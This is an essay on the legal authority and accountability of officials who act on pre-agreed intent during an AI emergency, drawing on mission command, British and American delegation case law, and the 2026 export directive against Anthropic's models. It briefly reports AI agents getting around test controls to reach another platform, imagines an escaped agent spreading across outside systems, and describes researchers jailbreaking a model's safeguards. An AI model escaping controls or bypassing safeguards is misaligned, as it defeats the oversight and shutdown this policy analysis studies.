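# Legitimacy and accountability when officials act on pre-agreed intent in an AI emergency

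## Acting on an agreed purpose instead of an order

Acting on pre-agreed intent means making a decision that no superior has approved, based on a purpose that superiors set out beforehand. Armed forces and fire services have long relied on this practice because the people closest to events often lose contact with the people in charge. The same problem arises in an AI emergency, an event in which an AI system or its misuse threatens serious harm within hours or days. If no superior answers, the decision may fall to the duty officer, the official or employee on shift. That person will often lack explicit authorization, which is approval of the particular act from someone with the power to give it. Whether the decision can stand anyway depends partly on law, partly on politics, and partly on how well the duty officer can explain it later.

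The problem became practical in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that pursue a task with software tools and little human direction) got around the controls on an internal OpenAI security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* in Homeland Security Newswire. Within days, two members of Congress proposed a law that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down (Stan 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). In October, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power to an escaped system both quickly and lawfully.

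### Mission command and the intent statement

In mission command, a superior states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates choose the means. Prussian reformers developed it in the nineteenth century as *Auftragstaktik*, after realizing that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Ulysses Grant's orders to William Sherman in April 1864 are an example. Grant told him to break up the Confederate army facing him and push as far as he could into enemy country, but left the method to him and asked to see his plan as early as possible. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) makes such initiative a duty as well as a permission. Subordinates should ask first if they have time, but if they cannot reach the commander, they must depart from orders that no longer fit the situation, so long as the new course stays within the commander's intent.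 They must then report when able.

An intent statement is a written purpose, with limits, that leaders agree on before a crisis so that subordinates can act on it when no order comes. The US Army wants the commander to write it personally, to describe the purpose and the conditions that should exist at the end, and to keep it to about a paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. American wildfire agencies have a civilian version for use when chaotic conditions cut the chain of command. *Leader's Intent*, a page from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which sets common standards for those agencies, divides the statement into the task, the reason for it, and how the situation should look once the job is done.

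The useful part of such a statement is usually the trade-off it settles. A duty officer given the purpose "Stop an uncontrolled system from spreading, and accept commercial loss to do it" knows that her superiors have already chosen containment over revenue. She would learn nothing new from "Respond appropriately to AI incidents". Even the more specific statement leaves her without guidance on customers' confidences or other people's property.

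Leaders can direct people in advance or from a distance in other ways, which differ from an intent statement mostly in whether they grant authority.

| Instrument | What the superior settles | What the subordinate decides | Does it confer authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A particular task | As much or as little as the order leaves open | Yes, within the superior's own powers |
| Standing procedure | The steps to take when a listed condition occurs | Whether the condition has occurred | Yes, for the listed steps |
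| Formal delegation | Who may use which power, from when, on what conditions | Whether and how to use the power | Yes, if the law lets the holder pass it on |
| Intent statement | The purpose, the desired result and the limits | The means | Not by itself |

US wildfire agencies delegate authority and state intent in separate documents. *Sample Delegations of Authority Agency Administrator to IMT and Leader's Intent* (2023), from the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC), contains templates for incident management teams (IMTs). In these, the head of the local land agency signs over full authority for the fire to the incident commander "within the framework of law", agency policy and any written direction, and the commander signs to accept it. The leader's intent letter is optional. NIFC describes it as background for the team and puts the strategy in a separate decision document. In one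 sample, for a fire in Colorado, the agency head amends the delegation two days after signing it, to authorize tracked vehicles for protecting a historic cabin. The original already listed protecting cultural features among its aims, but that evidently did not settle whether heavy machinery could be used.

In the US Army, a commander's official authority comes from law and regulation, and orders and standing procedures pass part of it down to subordinates. Army doctrine credits subordinates with "both responsibility and authority to fulfill the commander's intent", which could be read as making intent a source of authority, but intent guides how they use authority they already have. No such chain of authority connects a company and a government agency. If their leaders sign only a statement of shared purpose, it is good evidence of what they wanted, but it doesn't settle whether the person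 who acted on it was entitled to.

Soldiers do not all agree that intent should always replace instruction. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) call mission command one way of commanding among several, well suited to units that have lost contact and badly suited to some others. In their scheme, fast decisions and poor communications favour giving control to the person on the spot, while strategic risk, complex problems and a small number of operations favour keeping it higher up. An AI emergency at night has features of both, because it is fast and the senior people are asleep, but it is also rare, technically obscure and possibly grave. Hill and Niemi add that officers vary a good deal in judgement, so people with the same statement of intent will act differently when the facts are ambiguous. The US Army trains for this constantly, yet in its *TRADOC CG emphasizes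 the importance of mission command* (2019), General Townsend conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". A statement of intent that a company's lawyers drafted and nobody rehearsed is unlikely to work better.

The reasonable inference is that intent alone suits actions that can soon be undone. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a related distinction. He separates circuit-breakers, which engineers install beforehand, trip automatically and can be reset quickly, from escalatory measures such as shutting down networks or denying a system its computers, which need deliberate authorization at the national security level. His framework covers only catastrophic loss of control, so applying it to smaller events extends it beyond its scope. He also allows that some incidents may move faster than people can decide. An intent statement would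 not suit those incidents, because no one would have time to assess the situation and apply it. A standing procedure with a clear trigger would work better. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, had already asked the US government for something similar: plans for specific AI scenarios with "red-lines" that trigger them, regular drills, and a clearer division of duties among agencies.

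### Lawful, legitimate, defensible

Anyone judging such a decision has to ask whether it was lawful, whether it was legitimate, and whether the person who made it can defend it afterwards. It was lawful if the duty officer had the legal power to make it and broke no legal obligation in doing so. It was legitimate if people have good reason to accept it as rightly made, even if they dislike it, which depends on who decided, by what process and for whose benefit. To defend the decision, the officer needs evidence as well as a good choice, because she has to show people who already know how things turned out that the choice was sound given what she knew at the time.

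Three invented examples show that an official's decision can pass one of the tests of legality, legitimacy and accountability and fail another. In a drought, a water manager has a statutory power to cut supplies in whatever sequence he thinks fit, and he starts with the poorest district because its residents complain least. A court looking only at the text of the statute might find nothing wrong, but the residents have good reason to reject the decision. A harbour official with no power to close the port closes it anyway when a tanker begins to leak chlorine. The town, most of the shipowners and the minister may all think he did right, but a court could still hold the closure unlawful. An official at a power station has the authority to shut it down and uses it fairly, but keeps no record. When a committee asks six months later what she knew at the time, she has no way to show it.

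The answers on lawfulness, defence and legitimacy affect one another. A clear legal power makes a defence easier, and a harbour official whom everybody thanks may never be taken to court. But an intent statement can help a good deal with the defence, by showing what the leaders wanted before anyone knew the outcome, and somewhat with legitimacy, depending on who took part in agreeing it. It may not help at all with lawfulness.

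*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Usually the actor first informs the forum, then the two debate the conduct, and finally the forum judges it.

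Bovens defines accountability narrowly on purpose. A company that publishes a frank account of an incident on its website is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable unless a particular body can question the account and act on the answers. Consultation before a decision does not qualify either, because accountability concerns past conduct. For the same reason, an intent statement is not accountability, though it can provide the standard for judging officials' conduct afterward. Some scholars think explanation and debate are enough, but Bovens also requires the possibility of consequences. He chooses that word over "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get results.

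Bovens identifies at least five kinds of forum that officials in a democracy face: political ones such as parliaments, voters and the press; courts; administrative ones such as auditors and inspectors; professional peers; and social ones such as interest groups and clients. Each tends to ask for different information and apply its own standard of responsible conduct, so they are likely to reach different verdicts on the same act. He calls this the problem of many eyes. A court might rule against the harbour official while the legislature thanks him and other harbour engineers say he should have moved the tanker first. Bovens considers courts the most predictable of the five because they apply detailed legal standards.

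His subject is public authority, so his scheme fits a company's engineer less well. She answers to her employer and may be called before a court, but she is outside the political chain that runs from civil servant to minister to parliament, and most software engineers have no disciplinary tribunal like the ones that examine doctors. The official she speaks to by telephone may have to answer to all five kinds of forum.

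### One night, three acts

In this invented case, the head of an AI company and the head of a government agency sign a short intent statement months before an emergency. They agree that if an AI system gets out of control, the first aim is to stop it from spreading, and that both organizations will accept commercial loss to do so. The statement lists no measures and names no staff, and neither signatory delegates any legal power.

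One night the company's duty engineer finds that one of its AI agents is acting on other organizations' computer systems. She calls her manager, the head of security and the chief executive, but none of them answers. She does not know how the agent got out, how many copies of it are running, or whether it will stop if told to. Gruetzemacher adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which applies where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and the engineer cannot yet tell whether that is the case. She has to decide whether this is the event the two leaders had in mind before she can decide what they would have wanted.

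1. The engineer suspends the model for all customers.
2. She gives confidential facts about the incident to the agency.
3. The agency's duty officer orders a cloud provider, which rents computers to the company, to cut off the company's servers.

The suspension is closest to what the leaders wrote down. It affects the company's own product, the company can reverse it, and the statement accepts commercial loss. But the loss will not fall only on the company. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* (2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that rely on the model, and the operators of those services never agreed to bear that loss. The suspension may also not work. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* (2026) points out that stopping one's own service is different from stopping every copy of a model elsewhere, and that halting an agent may not cancel instructions it has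 already sent to other systems.

The disclosure costs little money but is irreversible. The engineer owes her employer a duty of confidence, and some of the facts may concern customers or the organizations whose systems the agent has entered. The agency needs those facts to help with containment, so the purpose in the statement favors telling it. The two leaders did not address whether a shared purpose releases her from her duty of confidence.

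When a public official orders the cloud provider to cut off the servers, he is directing a business that signed nothing. He may have excellent reasons, since the engineer has told him that suspending the model has not stopped the agent, and the servers are in a known place. Colgan and colleagues examined cutting electricity, which is a different measure from cutting off rented servers, but their conclusion suggests the difficulty he faces. They found that if private firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a power shutdown is through the courts. The official knows from the statement what his superior wants, but it gives the provider's night manager no reason to think that a caller from the agency can instruct her to disconnect a paying customer.

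## When an official may use a superior's legal power

The cloud provider's night manager has good reason to hesitate. The two leaders' intent statement sets out their aims, but signing it could not create a power to command people outside the agency. That power has to come from law, usually a statute. An official who gives an order without legal power acts ultra vires (beyond his powers), and a court can set the order aside.

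Legislators seldom give powers to duty officers. They usually name a minister, a commission or the head of an agency, and an official lower down has to show that he was entitled to use the power. Four questions settle whether he was:

1. Who holds the power under the statute?
2. May the holder pass it down?
3. Did the holder pass it down, in whatever form the law requires?
4. Did the official's act stay within the power?

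A bad answer to any one of these questions defeats the order. When an official passes a statutory power to a subordinate, lawyers call it subdelegation. In Britain, officials can often use a minister's power without a written delegation. American courts presume that the head of an agency may delegate a power to a subordinate, but a challenger can still question whether the head did so.

### Acting in the minister's name

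During the Second World War, an assistant secretary at the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory under regulations that gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. The owner argued that a commissioner should have made the decision in person. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal disagreed. In his judgment, Lord Greene pointed out that ministers have far more functions than they could personally attend to, and that departments must have made thousands of such requisitions.

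Under the Carltona principle, an official acts in the minister's name and needs no signed delegation, because the power stays with the minister. The official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. Lord Greene expected ministers to leave important matters to experienced officials, and thought that Parliament was the place to complain if they did not. In the passage that *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* reproduces, he limited the courts to checking that the act fell within the "four corners" of the statutory power and that the department acted in good faith. Judges have since added other grounds of review.

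Parliament can require a minister to decide in person, as it did in three places in the Immigration Act 1971. The House of Lords held that officials could use a fourth power in that Act, to give notice of intention to deport, because Parliament had not included similar words there. Judges find it harder when an Act gives no such indication. One question is whether a power can be so grave that only the minister may use it. In 1976 Mr Justice Brightman thought not. He let an inspector of companies use the Secretary of State's power to ask a court to wind up a company, though he called the power "most formidable". He observed that ministers often take important decisions themselves for political rather than legal reasons.

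### The detention of Gerry Adams

Gravity did matter in the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Internment, or detention without trial, had returned to Northern Ireland in August 1971. A 1972 order let the Secretary of State make an interim custody order against anyone he suspected of involvement in terrorism. The authorities had to release the person within 28 days unless the Chief Constable referred the case to a commissioner, who could order further detention.

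On 21 July 1973 a Minister of State, who ranks below the Secretary of State, signed such an order for Gerry Adams, later president of Sinn Féin. A commissioner decided that his detention should continue. Adams tried to escape on Christmas Eve 1973 and again the following July. In 1975 courts sentenced him to eighteen months for the first attempt and three more years for the second.

J.B.E. Hutton, legal adviser to the Attorney General, wrote in July 1974, before either trial, that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each case personally. The government later released his opinion under the rule that opened certain papers after 30 years, and Adams learned of it in October 2009. He obtained permission to appeal long after the deadline, lost in the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal in 2018, and won in the Supreme Court in May 2020.

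Both sides assumed that William Whitelaw, the Secretary of State in 1973, had not considered the case himself. The 1972 order expressly allowed a Minister of State to sign, so the signature was not the problem. Lord Kerr, writing for a unanimous court, focused on the order's separate paragraphs for making and signing. The first gave the power to make an interim custody order "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was a suspect. The next allowed any of three ranks of minister to sign an order "of the Secretary of State". If junior ministers could also make the decision, Lord Kerr saw no reason to separate the two functions or to describe the order as the Secretary of State's.

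The power allowed detention without trial, possibly without limit, and he took this as a sign that Parliament wanted the most senior person to decide. He also considered the workload. In *Doody*, a 1990s case about how long life prisoners must serve before release, the courts had let junior ministers decide, partly because the Home Secretary would otherwise have had to consider 274 cases in a single year. Whitelaw's workload was manageable by comparison, since his successor but one, Merlyn Rees, considered every interim custody order personally from March 1974.

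The order was therefore invalid, so the detention was unlawful and Adams could not be guilty of escaping from lawful custody. The court quashed both convictions, about 45 years after the trials. It did not ask whether Whitelaw would have agreed with his junior minister.

Lord Kerr also doubted whether courts should presume that officials may act for ministers. His provisional view was that courts should consider the framework of the legislation, its language and the importance of the subject, with no presumption either way. He did not need to decide the point, so later courts are free to disagree, but his remarks still unsettled government lawyers. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*, a note by barristers, suggested that departments might have to reconsider the general assumption that officials can act unless the statute clearly requires the minister. Daly (2020), in *Escape from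 Carltona?*, also read the judgment as casting doubt on how far the principle still applies. Anyone drafting a new emergency power should therefore name the officials who may use it.

### Parliament's answer

Parliament tried to reverse the ruling through sections 46 and 47 of the Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023, which retrospectively validated the old custody orders and barred claims for compensation. Ekins and Laws (2025), in *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, argue that the court misread the 1972 order and upset a settled understanding of Carltona. They are not neutral, since they had campaigned for the reversal, but both Houses did adopt the sections without a vote against.

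In February 2024 the High Court in Belfast declared the sections incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, in particular the rights to a fair hearing and to property. The new Labour government dropped the appeal but still wanted to prevent payouts. It introduced another bill in October 2025 and kept sections 46 and 47 in force until that bill could become law (The Irish Times, *New UK legislation moves to block payouts to Gerry Adams*, 2025). The Commons passed the bill by 330 votes to 178 a year later (The Irish Times, *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict*, 2026). In early December 2026 it passed its second reading in the Lords, the debate on its general principles, but it was not yet law (The Irish Times, *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment*, 2026).

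The government argued in *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), a written ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, that ministers at the time believed they were acting lawfully and that there was "no real doubt" the Secretary of State would have made the same decisions on the same material. This is a fair argument about whether the public should pay compensation, but a weak one about legal power, because the Secretary of State did not make the decisions himself.

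The clauses, as the government described them, apply only to interim custody orders. They would not establish a general presumption in favour of officials, although Ekins and Laws had drafted a bill to do that. Even if the clauses become law, the question Lord Kerr left open will remain unresolved for every other statute, including any future one on AI.

### Subordinates and outsiders in American law

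American courts presume that an official may pass a legal power to a subordinate, but not to someone outside the agency. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of their networks the established telephone companies must share with rivals. The FCC passed much of that decision to state regulators, and the companies sued. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, held that officials may subdelegate to subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but may subdelegate to outsiders, private or governmental, only if there is evidence that Congress allowed it.

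The judges reasoned that an agency remains responsible for what its own subordinates do, while a transfer to outsiders makes it less clear who is accountable. They added that outsiders may have aims that differ from the agency's, so policy can drift. The FCC replied that the statute did not forbid the transfer, but the court did not accept the statute's silence as permission. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, recalls that the earlier cases had seemed "a confusing mess" to him as a law clerk, and he credits the opinion with putting them in order.

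An agency can still use outsiders in three ways. It may make its own permission depend on another body's approval if the two decisions are reasonably connected, ask others to gather facts, and take their advice. It may not "rubber-stamp" that advice, and a vague claim to have the last word does not make the arrangement lawful. The agency in the scenario can therefore rely on the company engineer to report what the agent is doing and ask her which servers matter. It cannot let her issue orders to the cloud provider on its behalf, even if both leaders signed a statement of shared purpose.

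Congress can reserve a power to particular officials. The 1968 federal wiretap law let the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General whom he had specially designated, authorize applications to a judge. In October 1970 a prosecutor applied to tap the telephone of Nicholas Giordano, a narcotics suspect. The papers indicated that Will Wilson, an Assistant Attorney General, had approved the request. As the U.S. Supreme Court later described, the Attorney General's Executive Assistant had actually approved it, and somebody in Wilson's office had put Wilson's signature on the letter. In *United States v. Giordano*, the U.S. Court of Appeals called this the "Alice in Wonderland" world of Justice Department wiretap applications.

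In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could not rely on a general statute that allows the Attorney General to delegate any of his functions to any employee of the department. The Court reasoned that the statute did not override the wiretap law's specific list of officials, because Congress had wanted a senior official's judgement before anyone listened to a private conversation. It excluded the evidence, including what the police had heard under an extension that the Attorney General had approved himself, because the application for the extension relied on the first, unlawful tap.

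*United States v. Narducci* quotes another court's explanation of the restriction's purpose. Congress wanted a "publicly responsible official subject to the political process" to approve each wiretap, so that policy would be consistent and people would know whom to blame for abuse. A well-informed assistant could not serve that purpose, even if he made the same decision.

Of these cases, *United States v. Abramson*, decided by a U.S. Court of Appeals, comes closest to acting on known intent. When the Attorney General was unavailable, his Executive Assistant, Sol Lindenbaum, reviewed a wiretap request. Lindenbaum concluded from the Attorney General's decisions in earlier cases that the Attorney General would approve it, so he approved it himself. The government conceded these facts, and the court held that *Giordano* controlled the case. Lindenbaum probably knew his superior's mind better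 than any duty officer could learn it from a paragraph of pre-agreed intent, but under *Giordano* his approval was still invalid.

Courts care less about mistakes in the paperwork than about who made the decision. In *United States v. Chavez*, a companion case to *Giordano*, the Attorney General had approved a wiretap but the papers named someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court let the evidence in because the right person had approved the tap. The First Circuit (1975), another federal appeals court, accepted a designation that gave only a job title, "the Assistant Attorney General in charge of the Criminal Division". This matters for emergency planning because a delegation to a single post can survive a change of staff.

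### Who may hold significant authority

A proper delegation to a federal employee may still violate the Constitution. The Appointments Clause requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint every officer of the United States, and the most senior officers also need the Senate's consent. The Supreme Court counts as an officer anyone who holds a continuing position and exercises "significant authority" under federal law. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, rather than the commissioners, had chosen the administrative judge who heard a case against Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser. The Court held that such judges were officers because they held permanent posts, took testimony, ran trials and ruled on evidence. It ordered a new hearing before a different judge.

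In Lucia v. SEC, the Supreme Court declined to define significant authority more exactly, so the duty officer's position is uncertain. An employee who takes a night shift twice a month may not hold a continuing office, but a standing post with the power to disconnect a business looks more like one, and a lawyer for the business would say so. The agency can reduce the risk if its head personally appoints the duty officers, provided the agency counts as a department. A fresh hearing was a workable remedy for Lucia, but it would do little for a company that had already lost its servers.

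The problem could arise often, because American agencies routinely delegate power to career staff. Feinstein and Nou (2022) studied more than forty years of notices in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and found that when political appointees delegated their statutory authority, most of the powers went to civil servants. The appointees' successors rarely took those powers back. Appointees also delegated to civil servants more often just before a change of president, perhaps to entrench their preferences. Written delegation is therefore common, and an agency that relied on a statement of purpose instead of delegating power to its duty officer in writing will struggle to explain why.

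### Can a purpose imply a delegation?

The best argument for the duty officer is that leaders write an intent statement for the hours when nobody can reach them. If it gave nobody permission to act, signing it would have had no purpose, and a court should prefer a reading that gives it some effect. The leaders have chosen the aim and accepted the harm it may cause, so the official only has to find the means, much as the assistant secretary did with the factory. The agency's head signed the statement and can answer for what was done under it. British courts have also accepted since 1943 that authority can come from the ordinary working of a department, without any document.

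Court decisions give that argument some support. Most of the British cases below come from Lord Kerr's review of the case law in *Adams*, and the years are those of the published reports.

| Case | Power, and who held it | Who used it | Did the court accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carltona* (1943) | Requisition of property; Commissioners of Works | Assistant secretary | Yes |
| *Golden Chemicals* (1976) | Petition to wind up a company; Secretary of State | Inspector of companies | Yes |
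| *Harper* (1990) | Longer detention after arrest; Secretary of State | Junior minister | Yes |
| *Oladehinde* (1991) | Notice of intention to deport; Home Secretary | Immigration officials he had authorized | Yes |
| *Doody* (1993) | Minimum term for life prisoners; Home Secretary | Junior ministers | Yes |
| *McCafferty* (2009) | Recall of a released prisoner; Secretary of State | Minister of State | Yes |
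| *Adams* (2020) | Detention without trial; Secretary of State | Minister of State | No |
| *Giordano* (1974) | Approval of wiretap applications; Attorney General or designated assistant | Executive Assistant | No |
| *U.S. Telecom* (2004) | Decisions on network sharing; FCC | State regulators | No |

British courts accepted implied authority even where liberty was at stake, as in *Harper* and *McCafferty*. They did so when the official who acted belonged to the minister's department and the legislation gave no sign that the minister had to decide personally. In *Adams* and *Giordano* the judges found such a sign, so it did not matter how well the subordinate understood his superior.

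None of the successful cases rested on a shared purpose alone. The officials' jobs already included the relevant work, or the minister had chosen them for it. An intent statement can still be useful if it confers no authority, as in the US Army, where it guides people who hold authority from another source. A clear purpose may help to show that a department expected its duty officer to make such decisions, if his job description and past practice point the same way. If they do not, the statement shows only that the leaders wanted somebody to act, not that they had chosen him.

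### The order to the cloud provider

Suppose that a statute lets the head of the agency order a provider to suspend a customer's service in an emergency. This is a generous assumption, because Colgan and colleagues found little power over electricity. Without such a statute, the duty officer fails at the first question because his superior has no such power to delegate.

Suppose the director also signed a delegation months earlier. It lets the officer on duty in the agency's operations centre suspend a customer for up to 24 hours if an AI system is entering other people's computers and the officer has tried and failed to reach the director. If the statute does not reserve the decision to the director, an American court would presume that she could delegate it to a subordinate. The delegation names a post rather than a person, which the First Circuit accepted for wiretaps, and the roster shows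 who held the post that night. The officer must also have kept within the delegation's terms. They cover disconnecting the servers that the AI system is using, but not ordering the provider to erase the customer's data or leaving the servers off for a week. If the statute requires the director's personal decision, however, the delegation fails in the same way as the general delegation law did in *Giordano*.

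The American officer is in a much worse position if he has only the intent statement. The presumption means that the director was free to delegate, but it is no evidence that she did. He could argue that the agency's practice amounted to an unwritten delegation, but a statement that lists no measures and names no staff gives that argument little support. His case is also uncomfortably close to Lindenbaum's, because he couldn't reach his superior, correctly judged what she would want, and used her power.

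A British officer who works in a minister's department might do better, because *Carltona* does not require a written delegation. Disconnecting a business for a night also interferes with property and trade, as requisitioning a factory did, and is far less serious than indefinite detention. The provider has one good reply based on *Adams*, which is that AI emergencies are rare enough for a minister to decide each one personally, as Rees did with custody orders. The officer would answer that Parliament must have expected someone on shift to use a power meant for emergencies that develop within hours, and a court might well agree. Staff at an independent regulator cannot rely on *Carltona* so easily, because no minister answers to Parliament for each of their decisions, and they normally need a delegation under the regulator's own statute.

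The officer can ask the provider to disconnect the servers whatever his legal position, because a request needs no statutory power. The provider can then decide whether its contract with the company allows it to agree. He must tell the night manager plainly that he is asking, because if she believes the law compels her, he has in practice used a power he may not have.

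## Emergency powers over AI systems and who holds them

The director's delegation to her duty officers has effect only if a statute gives her the power she is delegating. In an AI emergency, officials in the United States and Britain would have to rely mostly on laws that legislators wrote for other purposes, such as weapons exports, sanctions, war production and floods. The European Union has a law on AI itself, but its enforcement rules are better suited to an investigation lasting several months than to an emergency that must be handled overnight. The laws differ in who may decide, what evidence that person needs, how far down the power can be delegated and who reviews its use. In June 2026, the US government used export controls against an AI company, and two of the company's models became unavailable worldwide within hours.

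### The directive to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to stop it from doing cybersecurity tasks. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

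Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of how serious this was. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had found only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

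At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its account. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited export-control law and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but he did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

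The document was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can send such a letter without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. It had sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 to stop unlicensed sales of certain chips to China and Russia with immediate effect.

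Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a user's nationality in real time, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this the "net effect" of the order. According to a law firm note, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users on short notice. With a few weeks' warning, it might have built a nationality check and cut off fewer users.

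Accounts differ on how long Anthropic had to comply. Spencer Fane says roughly 90 minutes, while five senators who later wrote to the administration described the directive as effective immediately. Anthropic's statement mentions no deadline. Under either timeline, the company had no time to apply for a licence or go to court before complying.

The restriction lasted 18 days. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His last letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of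 cases, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, had checked it. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane observes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

Congress asked who had made the decision and on what evidence. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said no such review was required, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve "is informed" letters. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House, but Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the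 letter. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of another part of the department.

On 4 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, sent nine questions to six senior officials and asked for answers within 30 days. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, gives the full text. The senators asked what standards the administration applies before it restricts a model, which laws it relies on, and whether those laws reach foreigners inside the United States. They also asked which agencies and officials make the decision, and how a company can present technical evidence, seek reconsideration or appeal. They accepted that the government may have had real security concerns. They were still asking who decides nearly two months after a cabinet member signed the letter, which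 suggests that people outside the administration knew little about the process.

### The argument over its lawfulness

Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Export regulations cover intangible "technology" as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as having exported it to that person's country. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that allow anyone with enough computers to run a copy, fit this scheme best. Rozenshtein also saw an argument that a model's answers might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled cyber tools. The government could then defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, provided it could show that Anthropic's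 safeguards were too weak to block those answers.

The main objection is that customers never receive the weights; they only send prompts to the company's computers and get replies. Mayer Brown lists three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that the power did not already exist. Export-control experts told the Miami Herald much the same in June.

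*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. It concludes that laborious extraction of a model's abilities should not count either.

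The provisions that Lutnick cited raise further problems for the government. One is a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence where there is "an unacceptable risk" of use by military intelligence. It covers a list of countries that includes China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide reach unprecedented. The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the export-control statute, permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is better suited to an emergency because it provides for informing a single company that it needs a licence. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, and Kessler's testimony does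 not show that the models went through one.

On these arguments, a licence requirement for the weights would probably survive a challenge, and a ban on remote use by every foreigner probably would not. Courts may never rule on the question, because the controls were withdrawn soon after they were challenged. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Courts also have limited room to review export controls. *The Captured Exception*, an essay by a writer who publishes as harmoniousdiscourse, points out that the statute exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution,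 but those claims are harder to win than a claim that officials decided carelessly.

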